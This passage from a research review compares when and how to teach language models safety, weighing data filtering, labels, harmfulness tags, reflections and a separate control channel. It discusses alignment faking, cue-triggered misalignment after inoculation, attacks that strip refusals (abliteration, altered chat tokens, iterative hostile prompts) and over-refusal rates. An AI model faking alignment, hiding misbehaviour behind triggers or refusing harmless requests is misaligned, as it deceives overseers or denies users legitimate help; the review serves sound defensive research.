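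The filter in MedSafetyWorld removed knowledge and still failed, so a developer also has to ask whether the model can derive the deleted facts from the remaining ones. A long laboratory procedure full of details that people found by trial and error should be hard to derive. Facts that follow from a harmless statement in one step are easy, and hacking seems to lie somewhere in between. Models will be able to derive more as they get better at reasoning, so a filter that works for a 7-billion-parameter model may not work for a much larger one.

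Even if deletion removes dangerous knowledge from a model, the model still has to learn to refuse when a user supplies that knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about biological threats when given the relevant abstract.

No experiment has yet directly compared deleting dangerous knowledge with deleting abusive text. One team would need to delete dangerous knowledge from one copy of a corpus, abusive text from a second and both from a third, then train a model on each copy and put all the models through the same post-training and attacks. The evidence so far comes from separate teams that used different corpora and tests, which could explain some of the difference in results between the two kinds of text.

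A developer who accepts the distinction would delete instructions for weapons and keep most insults, using labels, masking or comments. Commonly used scores are badly suited to this because toxicity classifiers tend to miss politely worded dangerous text, and SafeLM's recipe treats slurs and instructions for crimes the same way. Sorting the two would take separate classifiers for dangerous information and abusive language.

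## Whether safety is better taught during pretraining or afterwards

Most developers teach a model to behave safely only after pretraining. One good reason is that fine-tuning takes much less computation. Sam and colleagues needed 32 high-end graphics processors for six or seven days to pretrain each of their 1.7-billion-parameter models, but only four of the same processors for about four hours to fine-tune one. Pretraining therefore took about 300 times as many processor-hours. A developer who finds a mistake in the fine-tuning data can correct it and test the new model within a day. If the mistake is in the pretraining text, the developer has to pretrain again or accept its effects.

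Safety rules also change more often than pretrained models do. A company may want one version of its model to discuss drug doses with nurses and another to avoid the subject with children. If safety is taught after pretraining, both versions can share one pretrained model. Teaching it during pretraining fixes some of these choices months in advance, for every product built on the model.

Teaching safety after pretraining works by the usual tests. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that, after post-training with safety examples, the models they tested refused nearly all direct harmful requests, even models with no safety data in pretraining. This also takes little data. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples among 300,000 post-training conversations from zero to 60%. Attacks succeeded far less often once they added some safety examples, and raising the share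 above 5%, or 15,000 conversations, brought only modest further gains.

Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Post-training on that scale could teach a model much more than the brief fine-tuning in most experiments on when to teach safety.

One argument for teaching safety during pretraining is that pretraining covers far more situations than post-training, so it offers more chances to learn how a value applies. *Alignment Pretraining* also cites evidence that language models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies from pretraining. It adds that a capable model could notice that developers are changing its values and pretend to have the intended ones in order to keep its own, which test scores might not reveal. If that can happen, a model should already have good values when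 post-training begins, even if late correction produces the same scores. Tice and colleagues did not test this idea.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues made an early direct comparison. They took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of the pretraining token budget and trained them with human preferences for the rest. All the models were trained on the same documents in the same order. Korbak and colleagues tried each of their five objectives for this later training, tuned the settings separately and restarted the learning rate schedule, as developers usually do for fine-tuning.

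None of the late runs matched labelling from the start. The scores for personal data were as follows, where lower is better:

| Preferences used for | Tokens with preferences | Score | Roughly one detected item per |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of training | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 characters |
| The last 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 characters |
| The last 10% | 330 million | 0.0023 | 430 characters |

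The paper describes labelling from the start as two to three times as effective as the shortest late run, but by these scores the ratio is about 1.8. Labelling from the start also did much better on toxicity, but its advantage on Python style was less clear.

Korbak and colleagues then used another language model to attack the models, starting with hostile prompts written by people. In each round, they gave the attacking model four earlier prompts, chosen at random but favouring the most successful, and it wrote 20 new ones. In the personal data test, the model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds to reach the score that a model trained with labels only later had reached after one.

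These results don't isolate timing, because the model trained on labelled text from the start also got two or ten times as many labelled tokens as the others. Its score was still falling at the end of training, so the models that switched to labelled text later may have done worse only because they had less of it. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model's alignment is closely tied to the amount of feedback it receives. A cleaner test would be to label the first half of the text for one model and the second half for another.

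The late runs used 10% or 50% of all training, far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% used by the fine-tuning projects that Korbak and colleagues cite for comparison. Since the gap widened as the late stage got shorter, late correction on a normal budget might have done even worse. But the comparison leaves out the most important alternative, reinforcement learning, which is the standard way to use human feedback. Korbak and colleagues tried it and excluded it because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. That may reflect the difficulty of applying it to a 124-million-parameter model, and developers have had several years to improve it since. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding labels late, but weak evidence against the strongest form of late correction.

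### Harmfulness tags early and late

Maini and colleagues asked the same question about the harmfulness tag. After benign fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on a model trained with the tag in pretraining, and about 30% of the time on a model that had standard pretraining and was trained with the tag only in post-training. They conclude that fine-tuning with the tag doesn't remove unsafe behaviour that a model learned earlier.

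However, the two models seem to differ in more than the timing of the tag. The 8% matches the result for SafeLM's full recipe, with all its other safety data. The study's other results allow a rough separation of the two effects:

| Model | ASR without tags | ASR with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretraining text, tags only in post-training | 38.8% | about 30% |
| Pretraining text with all the safety data, tags from pretraining on | 20.0% | about 8% |

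If these figures are comparable, the late tag removed about 9 percentage points and the early tag about 12. The tag's timing would then account for only about 3 of the 22 points between the two tagged models, and the rest of the safety data for the other 19. The early tag looks better in relative terms, since it cut the rate by about three-fifths and the late tag by less than a quarter, but the 8% also depends on SafeBeam.

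The result still favours pretraining over post-training, because the rest of the safety data went into pretraining too, but it isn't mainly about tags. To measure the effect of when tags are introduced, Maini and colleagues would need a model with all the other safety data in pretraining and the tag only in post-training.

### Four starting points

Sam and colleagues varied the timing more finely. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced SafeLM's safety data after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the tokens. Until that point, each model trained only on text that the classifiers had marked as safe. The 100% model was therefore pretrained entirely on filtered text, and its safety training came only afterwards. All the models then had the same post-training, which included refusals. Sam and colleagues tested one version of the recipe with harmfulness tags and another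 with only the rewritten text and refusals.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Attack with optimized prompt endings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

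The differences were clearest after benign fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues suggest that, with ordinary sampling, a model learns more durable safety if it first learns general knowledge from safe text. They note that people likewise learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies.

This explanation gets some support from a flaw in the design, which Sam and colleagues acknowledge. Models that start later are trained on less safety data. If the mixture stayed constant after the starting point, the 60% model was trained on two-fifths as much as the 0% model. Yet it was safer after both pretraining and post-training, so the amount of safety data can't explain its advantage. Recency can't explain it either, because both models were still being trained on safety data at the end of pretraining. The remaining difference was the 60% model's long opening stretch of safe text.

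Another possible reason is that, in the tagged version of the recipe, a model that learns the tag also learns to write the harmful passages around it. Starting early gives it more training on both, but ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag, so the extra training on writing harmful text could outweigh the benefit.

SafeBeam does use the tag, and it can only steer a model well if the tag's probability reliably separates safe continuations from harmful ones. To see whether early training improved this separation, Sam and colleagues used linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, here after the last token of a passage, and tries to tell safe text from harmful text. They trained each one on 500 safe and 500 harmful passages. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the internal activity. The probe computes

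p(harmful | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Because the probe can only draw a flat boundary through the space of possible activity, it succeeds when the model already keeps the two kinds of text apart. The probes did best on models that had safety data from the start. Without tags, starting early helped only slightly, but with them the improvement was much larger. The first and middle layers showed the same trend as the last, with less separation overall.

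The probe results are consistent with the SafeBeam results, but the model that best separated harmful from safe text was not the safest under ordinary sampling. A model can represent this distinction without using it when generating text, and SafeBeam forces the model to use it.

The difference in quantity is a problem here. The 0% model saw the most tagged text, so it might have learned the tag well because it saw many examples, not because it saw them early. Sam and colleagues could test this by giving the models that started later a higher density of tagged text, so that every model saw the same number of tags.

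The results for the attack with optimized endings don't fit this account. SafeBeam worked best against it when the safety data started at 20% or 60%, which Sam and colleagues call surprising but don't explain. It may be chance, because each setting had only one pretraining run. The study's error bands come from repeated sampling and probe training, so they don't measure how much results would vary between pretraining runs with the same setting.

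### The same data at different times

To separate timing from quantity, an experiment has to hold the total amount of special data fixed. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, did so with texts about music instead of safety data. They chose a set of music texts D and put a share λ of it into pretraining and the remaining 1 − λ into post-training, so every model read each text once. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry and measured two losses:

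immediate loss = L(model after post-training; D)

retained loss = L(model after further fine-tuning; D)

Both are the model's prediction error on held-out music texts, so lower is better. The first corresponds to a safety-trained model's behaviour on release, and the second to its behaviour after a customer fine-tunes it.

The more music the models read in pretraining, the higher their immediate loss and the lower their retained loss. Saving all the music for post-training gave the best score on release, but models that had read some of it earlier scored best after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should divide such data between the two stages. They theorize that early exposure lets a model store a skill in specialized features, which later training disturbs less.

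In another experiment, Feng and colleagues continued post-training until it stopped helping. The loss immediately afterwards was nearly the same whatever the models had read in pretraining, but the models with early exposure still forgot less. Similarly, in the SafeLM experiments, all the models looked equally safe until Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on mathematics. A developer who tests a model only at release could easily miss the benefit of early training.

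*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) supports the same view for specialist subjects. It finds that replay, mixing earlier general data into later training, doesn't replace early exposure to the specialist data. But learning a subject such as music is different from learning to refuse harmful requests. The controlled budget tests by Feng and colleagues also used models of only 135 million parameters and measured prediction error, so they show only that timing can matter when the amount of data is fixed.

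Minder and colleagues applied a similar control to values. One model read the assistant's reflections throughout pretraining. A second read the same reflections only in midtraining. It saw the annotated documents again at that point, but trained only on the reflections in them. Both models therefore trained on exactly the same tokens, in a different order. The table gives the advantage of the early model in percentage points:

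| Measure | 1.7B model, 100B tokens | 3B model, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Correct answers on the hardest questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

On the full set of questions about the constitution, the early model's advantage was about the same at both sizes. The midtraining model resisted attacks as well as the early model or slightly better. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals learned in post-training. A third model was trained on the reflections at both stages. It kept the early model's advantage on values and resisted attacks better than the early model did, though it was also trained on every reflection twice.

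The growing advantage is the best evidence that early training matters for values, and it suggests that small experiments can miss the effect. But it comes from one run at each of two model sizes, which is too few to tell whether the trend would continue in a commercial model.

The early model may also have had an advantage because it learned each document and the reflection on it together, whereas the midtraining model learned the reflection much later. Perhaps a model absorbs the values best when it learns a text and the comment on it together, whether early or late in training. That would fit the poor constitution score of the small model that trained on reflections but not on the harmful documents. Minder and colleagues could test this by giving one model reflections in the first half of pretraining and another in the second half, while training both normally on the documents.

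### A late addition that worked almost as well

Tice and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for starting early. They trained their main model on about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, spread throughout pretraining and midtraining. A second model got about 500 million tokens of these stories, in midtraining only. A third got none until after midtraining, when it was trained on an extra billion tokens, half synthetic stories and half ordinary midtraining text.

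Before post-training, the late additions changed the models' choices more than the early ones did, with a tenth of the synthetic data. This also worked in the wrong direction, since stories about misbehaving AI had a stronger effect when they came late. After post-training, the model with good examples throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, and the one that read them only at the very end did so 15.2% of the time. (The earlier figure of 9% for the first model came with an instruction to behave well.)

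Two points is a small gain for ten times as much synthetic data, and the late method takes far less compute. Each full pretraining run in this study took about 20,000 processor-hours, whereas a developer can train an existing model on a billion more tokens with a tiny fraction of that. The developer can also try several versions of the stories before choosing one. Safety training before post-training therefore doesn't require starting from scratch, which removes much of the objection that it takes too much compute.

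This result seems to conflict with that of Minder and colleagues, whose midtraining model did not improve on moral dilemmas. The difference may be that the stories closely matched many of the test questions, whereas a model trained on reflections on ordinary web pages has to work out what they imply for an AI in a dilemma. Adding text late may be enough when it covers the situation directly, but more general values may take longer to develop. Testing this would require adding both kinds of text at both times and scoring every model on the same unfamiliar dilemmas.

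### Which outcomes depend on timing

Refusal of plainly worded harmful requests doesn't seem to depend on timing, since ordinary post-training teaches models with very different pretraining to refuse them. Resistance to cleverly worded attacks depends on timing only weakly. Midtraining was enough in the study by Minder and colleagues, and Sam and colleagues found that, under ordinary sampling, the starting point made no clear difference to how well the optimized attacks they tried worked. Li and colleagues got stronger resistance from safety verdicts, but this can't be attributed to timing because their baseline had no verdicts in post-training either.

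The evidence for acting before post-training is stronger when customers will fine-tune the model. Studies by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues both suggest this, and the music experiments offer a possible reason. Not every early method helps, however. Minder and colleagues found that early reflections did not clearly protect refusals from further training. A provider that controls the fine-tuning can mix in a few safety examples, so early training is more useful to a developer who releases the weights and can't supervise later fine-tuning.

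A detector inside the model, such as SafeLM's tag, also seems to work better when its training starts early, though nobody has yet separated this effect from that of training on more tags.

Timing may matter most for values. When Minder and colleagues raised the share of safety examples in post-training to as much as 60%, the models resisted attacks better but hardly improved on the constitution or the dilemmas. At every share, the models trained with reflections from the start stayed ahead on both, so adding more of the usual safety post-training did not make up for the missing early training. But these safety examples dealt with harmful requests from users, not dilemmas such as whether to report a fabricated drug trial. A stronger test of post-training would include data about such dilemmas and use reinforcement learning on the scale that large developers now use.

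Even the values taught during pretraining affected the models' choices in dilemmas only when post-training included answers that matched them. A developer who wants this benefit therefore has to plan both stages together, and loses some freedom to change the rules later.

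## Whether unwanted behaviour can be brought back

Labels, tags, verdicts and reflections all leave harmful text in the training data, so the model learns to write that text no matter how early its safety training starts. One objection is that somebody can get the model to write it again. A "bad" label may make this easier, because it links the unwanted text to a single setting. A company that hosts its own model can stop users from setting the label, but anyone who downloads the weights can set it as they like, just as they can bypass SafeBeam or the safety verdicts.

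What a model produces when prompted with the label for harmful text depends on the threshold for applying that label. In their toxicity experiment, Korbak and colleagues attached the "bad" token to about 95% of sentences, most of them ordinary web text, while NVIDIA applied its toxic label only to samples that were probably toxic. Labelling only the worst text therefore makes the label more dangerous when it is used as a prompt.

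Even if the developer deleted the "bad" token from the vocabulary before releasing the weights, the model would still contain what it learned from the sentences labelled with that token, and a little fine-tuning might connect this to a new cue. Korbak and colleagues did not test this. Deleting harmful text from the training data has an advantage here, at least for technical knowledge, since fine-tuning taught the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* only part of what they had missed.

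### Ten rounds of hostile prompts

Most attackers can't change the label or the weights, so they can only attack through the prompt. Korbak and colleagues imitated such an attacker in the ten-round test mentioned earlier. They used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, as the attacking model, and ran the test ten times for each model and task.

On toxicity and personal data, the labelled models still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones at the end. Labelling and filtering were the most robust methods across the three tasks. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. It also led on toxicity with a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, so its lead didn't depend on InstructGPT's search.

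However, all these models got worse from round to round, and their scores had not clearly levelled off after the tenth. The tenfold advantage therefore applies to an attacker who stops after ten rounds. The score is also an average over all prompts collected so far, including failed ones, so the best prompts did more damage than the average. InstructGPT dates from 2022, and a current model would probably find better prompts in fewer rounds.

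This decline is weak evidence against labels in particular, because the filtered models, which have no "bad" token, declined too. The document-level filter used for those models let some bad sentences through, but hostile prompts probably work to some extent on any model that writes fluently.

### Misbehaviour behind a cue

A safety test can miss behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in fine-tuned chat models. They started from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. After training on insecure code, for example, a model may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

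Developers have several ways to prevent this. They can dilute the bad examples with harmless ones, follow them with harmless training, or change the prompts in the training data so that the bad answers seem acceptable. All of these looked successful on the usual test, a set of eight open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Dubiński and colleagues then added cues that resembled the bad training data, such as a fishing trip in place of a road trip, or an instruction to format the answer as computer code. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers:

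| Training data | Model | Usual questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes for other dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching and similar purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

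When the cue was present, the misbehaviour was as broad as before and not limited to fish or code. The results also differ considerably in seriousness. Later harmless training nearly removed the problem, leaving a rate of 0.4%, compared with 25% for a model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code. The teaching result was clear only in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers just 0.3% of the time when the question came with a similar note about preparing class materials.

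Inoculation prompting is another way to make bad answers seem acceptable, and the method most similar to the "bad" token. The developer puts a fixed instruction in front of every bad example so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and doesn't adopt it in general. In one experiment, the instruction described the model as a malicious assistant. GPT-4.1 trained this way on insecure code behaved well with no instruction, but misbehaved under some harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI."

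A second experiment used 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same answer format as the 90 examples. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." The new models almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction, but did so nearly every time they were given that one. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The rates varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the behaviour came back only when the models were given a very similarly worded instruction.

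Two changes to the training data reduced the problem without eliminating it. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong quiz answers, it misbehaved under the original instruction 21.6% of the time if another model had written the answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, misbehaved 18.4% of the time after training on answers from a model that did not reason first, and 3.1% after training on answers with their written reasoning. Most of that improvement may have little to do with the reasoning text, because the rate fell to 6.3% even when the team removed the reasoning and kept only the final answers.

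### How far this applies to pretraining

All of these experiments were short fine-tuning runs on finished chat models, so the results apply only partly to pretraining. The dilution results apply best, since every pretraining corpus mixes some bad text with a lot of harmless text. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad examples in such a mixture could also leave cues behind, but they did not test this by pretraining models.

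The evidence on rewriting is less direct. The teaching data kept the insecure code and changed only the request, whereas SafeLM's recipe replaces the harmful passage, which leaves less harmful material for a cue to bring back. Still, the result makes it more plausible that SafeLM is vulnerable to requests framed as lessons, as Minder and colleagues suspected.

A model trained with labels is meant to write abuse after the "bad" token and nowhere else. Worryingly, inoculated models also showed the unwanted behaviour in response to cues that nobody had chosen, including instructions with the opposite meaning. NVIDIA's experiments are somewhat reassuring, because the models wrote far less toxic text after "non-toxic" than after "toxic", even though the labels differ only by a prefix. Those models were trained on many examples of both labels, whereas the models inoculated on insecure code were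 given the malicious-assistant instruction in every example and had no contrasting examples.

A direct test would compare a labelled model with a filtered one trained on the same corpus. Researchers would give both models polite prompts that resemble the "bad" sentences in topic or format, and check whether the labelled model writes more abuse.

### Removing refusals and training further

Minder and colleagues tested more directly whether pretraining makes good behaviour hard to remove. They disturbed their post-trained 3-billion-parameter models in two ways that are open to anyone who holds the weights. First, they changed the chat format at the time of use, replacing the special assistant token with the plain word "assistant". Second, they applied abliteration, an edit that suppresses the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing.

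Both changes largely eliminated refusals in every model, including those trained with reflections, but left general ability unchanged. The models with reflections lost the most, partly because they had resisted attacks best beforehand. Minder and colleagues suggest another possible reason, known as the alignment paradox, which is that training a model to represent harmful behaviour more clearly may also make that representation easier for an attacker to target.

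The effect of the chat format is surprising because the change is so small. The models had learned to refuse after one particular token, much as a labelled model learns to write clean text after the "good" token. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the choice of token hardly matters in post-training, because those models were tested in the same format in which they had learned to refuse. Here, the format changed after training.

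The models' values were more robust than their refusals. Their choices in moral dilemmas and answers about the constitution changed little with the new format. Abliteration lowered the scores, but the two models that had read reflections from the start of pretraining still scored higher than the others. Minder and colleagues conclude that values are more deeply ingrained in these models than refusals are.

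That conclusion may be too strong, because the comparison favours values. Abliteration targets refusal, and the value tests only compare the probabilities of written options, so a model can do well on them without refusing anything. A fairer comparison would also involve suppressing an internal direction associated with a value such as honesty, and testing whether the models with early reflections still chose the honest option more often.

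In a further test, they trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, which stands in for a customer's harmless data. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Scores on the constitution and the dilemmas fell for every model, but the models with early reflections kept their lead. (The team had to change the test format here, because the models could no longer answer with a single letter.)

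In music experiments by Feng and colleagues, models forgot less of what they had first read in pretraining. The loss of refusals does not necessarily contradict this, because the reflections are comments on documents, and these models saw refusals of users' requests only in post-training. To protect refusals through early exposure, a developer might have to put refusals themselves into pretraining, as SafeLM does. The evidence that this works is mixed. After mathematics training, SafeLM kept most of its refusals in its developers' tests but lost many in Li and colleagues' tests.

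Mixing some of the original safety examples into the chemistry data worked much better. When Minder and colleagues added 3,000 of them, making up 5% of the mix, the success rate of harmful requests fell back to about 2% for every model, including the one with no reflections. The models also recovered most of what they had lost on values. But like the 200 examples that Li and colleagues mixed in, this does not protect against someone who wants the harmful behaviour back, because that person will leave such examples out.

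### A control channel that text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues designed their separate control channel to stop the user's text from overriding a label. A worked example shows how much this can help. In their formula, f is the kind of text that the model takes itself to be continuing:

p(x | context) = Σ p(x | context, f) · p(f | context)

Suppose x is the word "moron", and f is either polite or abusive. Let the word have a probability of 0.0001 in polite text and 0.02 in abusive text. If the context suggests a 1% chance that the text is abusive, the word gets

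0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0003

Now let a user add several insults, which raise that chance to 90%:

0.10 × 0.0001 + 0.90 × 0.02 ≈ 0.018

The word has become about 60 times more likely, although the model has learned nothing new about polite or abusive writing. A "good" token at the start may not outweigh those insults. But if the operator sets f to polite through the separate channel, the probability returns to 0.0001. The first factor still depends on the context, so a user who asks the model to repeat the word may well succeed.

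Castillo and colleagues trained the model to use this channel by dividing the training text into segments of roughly 256 tokens and supplying features for each one. Their 3-billion-parameter model used 844 features, while the earlier 400-million-parameter model used 2,074.

The features describe the segment that the model is about to predict, so they give away part of the answer. This is deliberate. If C is the earlier text, Y the next segment and F its features, the most that the model can gain by reading the channel is

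I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The gain is the uncertainty about the next segment given only the earlier text, minus the uncertainty given both the earlier text and the features. If the earlier text made the next segment obvious, the channel would not help the model predict it. The team therefore cut the documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and joined the pieces to parts of other documents, which made the next segment harder to predict from the earlier text. In the 400-million-parameter model, this made steering at full strength about 12% more effective.

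When the model writes something new, there is no next segment to take features from. It predicts them from the text so far, and this brings back the factor p(f | context) that the design was supposed to remove. The operator can blend these predictions with chosen features:

features used = (1 − s) · predicted + s · chosen

At s = 0 the model uses its own predicted features, and at s = 1 it uses the operator's instead. In the 3-billion-parameter model, steering had little effect up to s = 0.5 and became strong only near 1. The attack tests all used s = 1, so they measure how well the model resists attacks when the operator fixes the features, not how it behaves when it predicts them itself. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the predicted features through the prompt, though they expect this to require access to the model's internals.

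### Results under attack

The operator in these tests wanted a particular concept to appear in the model's answers, such as electrical circuits or database operations, and the attacker added text to the prompt to keep it out. A judge model scored the presence of the concept from 0 to 2. One comparison was with Qwen2.5-3B, a much more heavily trained open model, which received the concept as an instruction in its prompt. Another was with Pythia-2.8B, an older open model that the team fine-tuned to follow such instructions. The table gives average scores before and after each attack, over 50 concepts:

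| Attack | 3B model with control channel | Fine-tuned Pythia | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts improved by a language model | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.24 → 0.32 |
| Prompts from an attacker trained by trial and error | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.22 → 0.27 |
| Direct optimization of the model's numerical input | 1.30 → 1.06 | 1.66 → 0.56 | 1.25 → 0.56 |

The control channel lost the smallest share of its effect in every case. Qwen's results show how easily a second instruction in the prompt can cancel the first. The fine-tuned Pythia is a more useful comparison because it learned from the same example conversations as the new model. It followed the concept more strongly than the new model before the attacks and after the first one, but lost this advantage under the other two.

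Differences between models could explain part of these results, so the team also compared the 400-million-parameter model with a conventional model of nearly the same size, trained by the same recipe. After the attacks, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the conventional model scored at most 0.83 with any of the steering methods the team used. But the conventional model had scored only about 0.9 at best before the attacks, and the two models lost similar shares of their scores. At this size, the channel made steering stronger but did not clearly make it harder to undo.

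Neither comparison separates the effect of the channel from that of the richer labels. Pretraining a model with the same features written as ordinary tokens in its text would separate the two. The scores are also rough, since the judge agreed exactly with human raters about the presence of a concept only 60% of the time. The human raters agreed with each other slightly less often.

The tests also differ from a safety setting, because all the concepts were harmless and the attacker tried to remove something the operator wanted. A safety control has to keep out something the attacker wants. Castillo and colleagues did test suppression, but without an attacker. Reversing the signal for a concept suppressed it well. Describing in words what the model should avoid made the concept more prominent, apparently because the program that turns descriptions into features picked out the concept but not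 the negation.

The channel gives little protection against someone who can access the model's internals. Subtracting the direction for a concept from the model's internal activity removed up to 39% of the concept while the answers stayed reasonably fluent, which is in the middle of the range for the other steering methods. An attack that could also alter extra vectors attached to each input token cut the score from 1.33 to 0.38. Anyone with the weights can act as the operator, so if the list includes a feature for abusive or dangerous text, they can turn it on without such attacks.

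## What the methods cost in capability, helpfulness and labelling

None of the methods described so far makes misuse impossible, so a developer has to weigh the protection each one offers against its drawbacks. A model may become less capable or refuse harmless requests, and scoring or rewriting millions of documents takes a lot of computing time. The scores are also often wrong, and the errors affect some subjects and groups of people more than others.

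### Scores on standard tests

Strict deletion makes a model worse. In Welbl and colleagues' tests, the strictest filter, which kept 22% of the documents, reduced a model with 1.4 billion parameters to roughly the level of an unfiltered one with 417 million at predicting text from C4. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The mildest filter mainly affected the prediction of toxic text. Loss (prediction error) rose from 2.62 to 3.16 on C4 documents that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but only from 2.30 to 2.33 on those that scored below 0.1.

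In experiments by Korbak and colleagues and by NVIDIA, labelling did little harm to scores on most standard tests, though it made models worse at programming. Rewriting also seems to do little harm. On the nine tests used by Maini and colleagues, a model trained on raw data and one trained on the safest pages did about equally well. Adding rewritten pages raised the average score from 42.7% to 43.5%, and then adding refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 42.9%.

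Several of these tests measure very little at this model size. CommonsenseQA offers five answers per question, so guessing scores 20%, and the four models scored between 18.8% and 20.9%. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, they scored between 27% and 29%. None solved more than 8% of the GSM8K problems, and the model with all the safety data solved the fewest. These results can't show whether rewriting damages harder skills, because models with 1.7 billion parameters hardly have them.

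Sam and colleagues compared models by when the safety data started. The last column below follows from their published scores:

| Safety data added after | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of pretraining | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| 100% (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

They suggest that early safety data mildly improves ability because the synthetic text is high quality. But nearly all of the first model's lead over the last comes from one general knowledge quiz. The 60% model trained on rewritten pages for the last two-fifths of pretraining, yet did no better on the quiz than the model that never saw them, which is odd if those pages supply missing facts. All four quiz scores were also far below SafeLM's, so some difference in training or testing between the two studies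 evidently affected scores more than anything either study varied.

Reflections had little effect on general ability in most of the models Minder and colleagues trained. The exceptions were the two 3-billion-parameter models that read reflections in midtraining, which scored slightly lower. The team suggests that the drop was due to chance or that learning the persona displaced some factual knowledge. The training procedure could also be the cause, because the final stage for these models had almost three times as many steps as usual, and its annotated documents taught them only the reflections. However, the smaller models went through the same change without a drop, so chance may be the best explanation.

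Some labels make pretraining more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a method called MeCo, which puts each document's web address before the text for most of pretraining. The final phase omits the addresses so that the model learns to work without them. This sped up pretraining by up to 33%, with negligible extra computation. The evidence comes from single runs without post-training.

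MeCo's final phase addresses the same mismatch that Korbak and colleagues tried to reduce by leaving 1% of sentences unlabelled. With safety labels, though, an unlabelled final phase that uses the whole corpus would train the model on the mix of good and bad text again, this time without labels. A developer could avoid this by limiting that phase to text that earned the "good" label, but these studies did not test that approach.

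### Refusing harmless requests

Maini and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 300 harmless requests from PHTest that touch on controversial subjects. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal. Safety pretraining did not increase refusals, although Maini and colleagues acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction.

Minder and colleagues got a much worse result for SafeLM. They averaged its refusal rates on two sets of harmless requests that sound sensitive, 962 from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. SafeLM's average was 33.2%, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models of the same size.

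The two findings are compatible because Maini and colleagues gave all their models the same basic post-training, whereas SafeLM differed from Minder and colleagues' models in both pretraining and post-training. When Minder and colleagues gave SafeLM's pretrained model their own post-training, its refusal rate fell to 17.3%, which is within four points of the lowest rate among their own models and almost equal to the highest. SafeLM's excess refusals therefore came mainly from its post-training, and the refusal dialogues and moral lessons in its pretraining text contributed little.

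The amount of safety data in post-training probably doesn't explain the difference in over-refusal. Both teams took their safety examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and these made up about a tenth of each mix. But Minder and colleagues had Qwen write new answers under the constitution, while SafeLM was trained on existing answers, some of them with harmfulness tags. Minder and colleagues also trained models on the original answers, and measuring over-refusal in those models would show how much the new answers helped.

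Attacks on SafeLM also succeeded more often after this change, so some of its resistance seems to have come from refusing anything that sounded dangerous.

Sam and colleagues tested their models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. With standard sampling, the models that received safety data from the start or after 20% of pretraining complied slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, early safety data led to slightly more refusals, but a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful. Alpaca is an easy test because few of its requests sound dangerous. An overcautious model is more likely to refuse a harmless question that does sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

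### Errors in the safety scores

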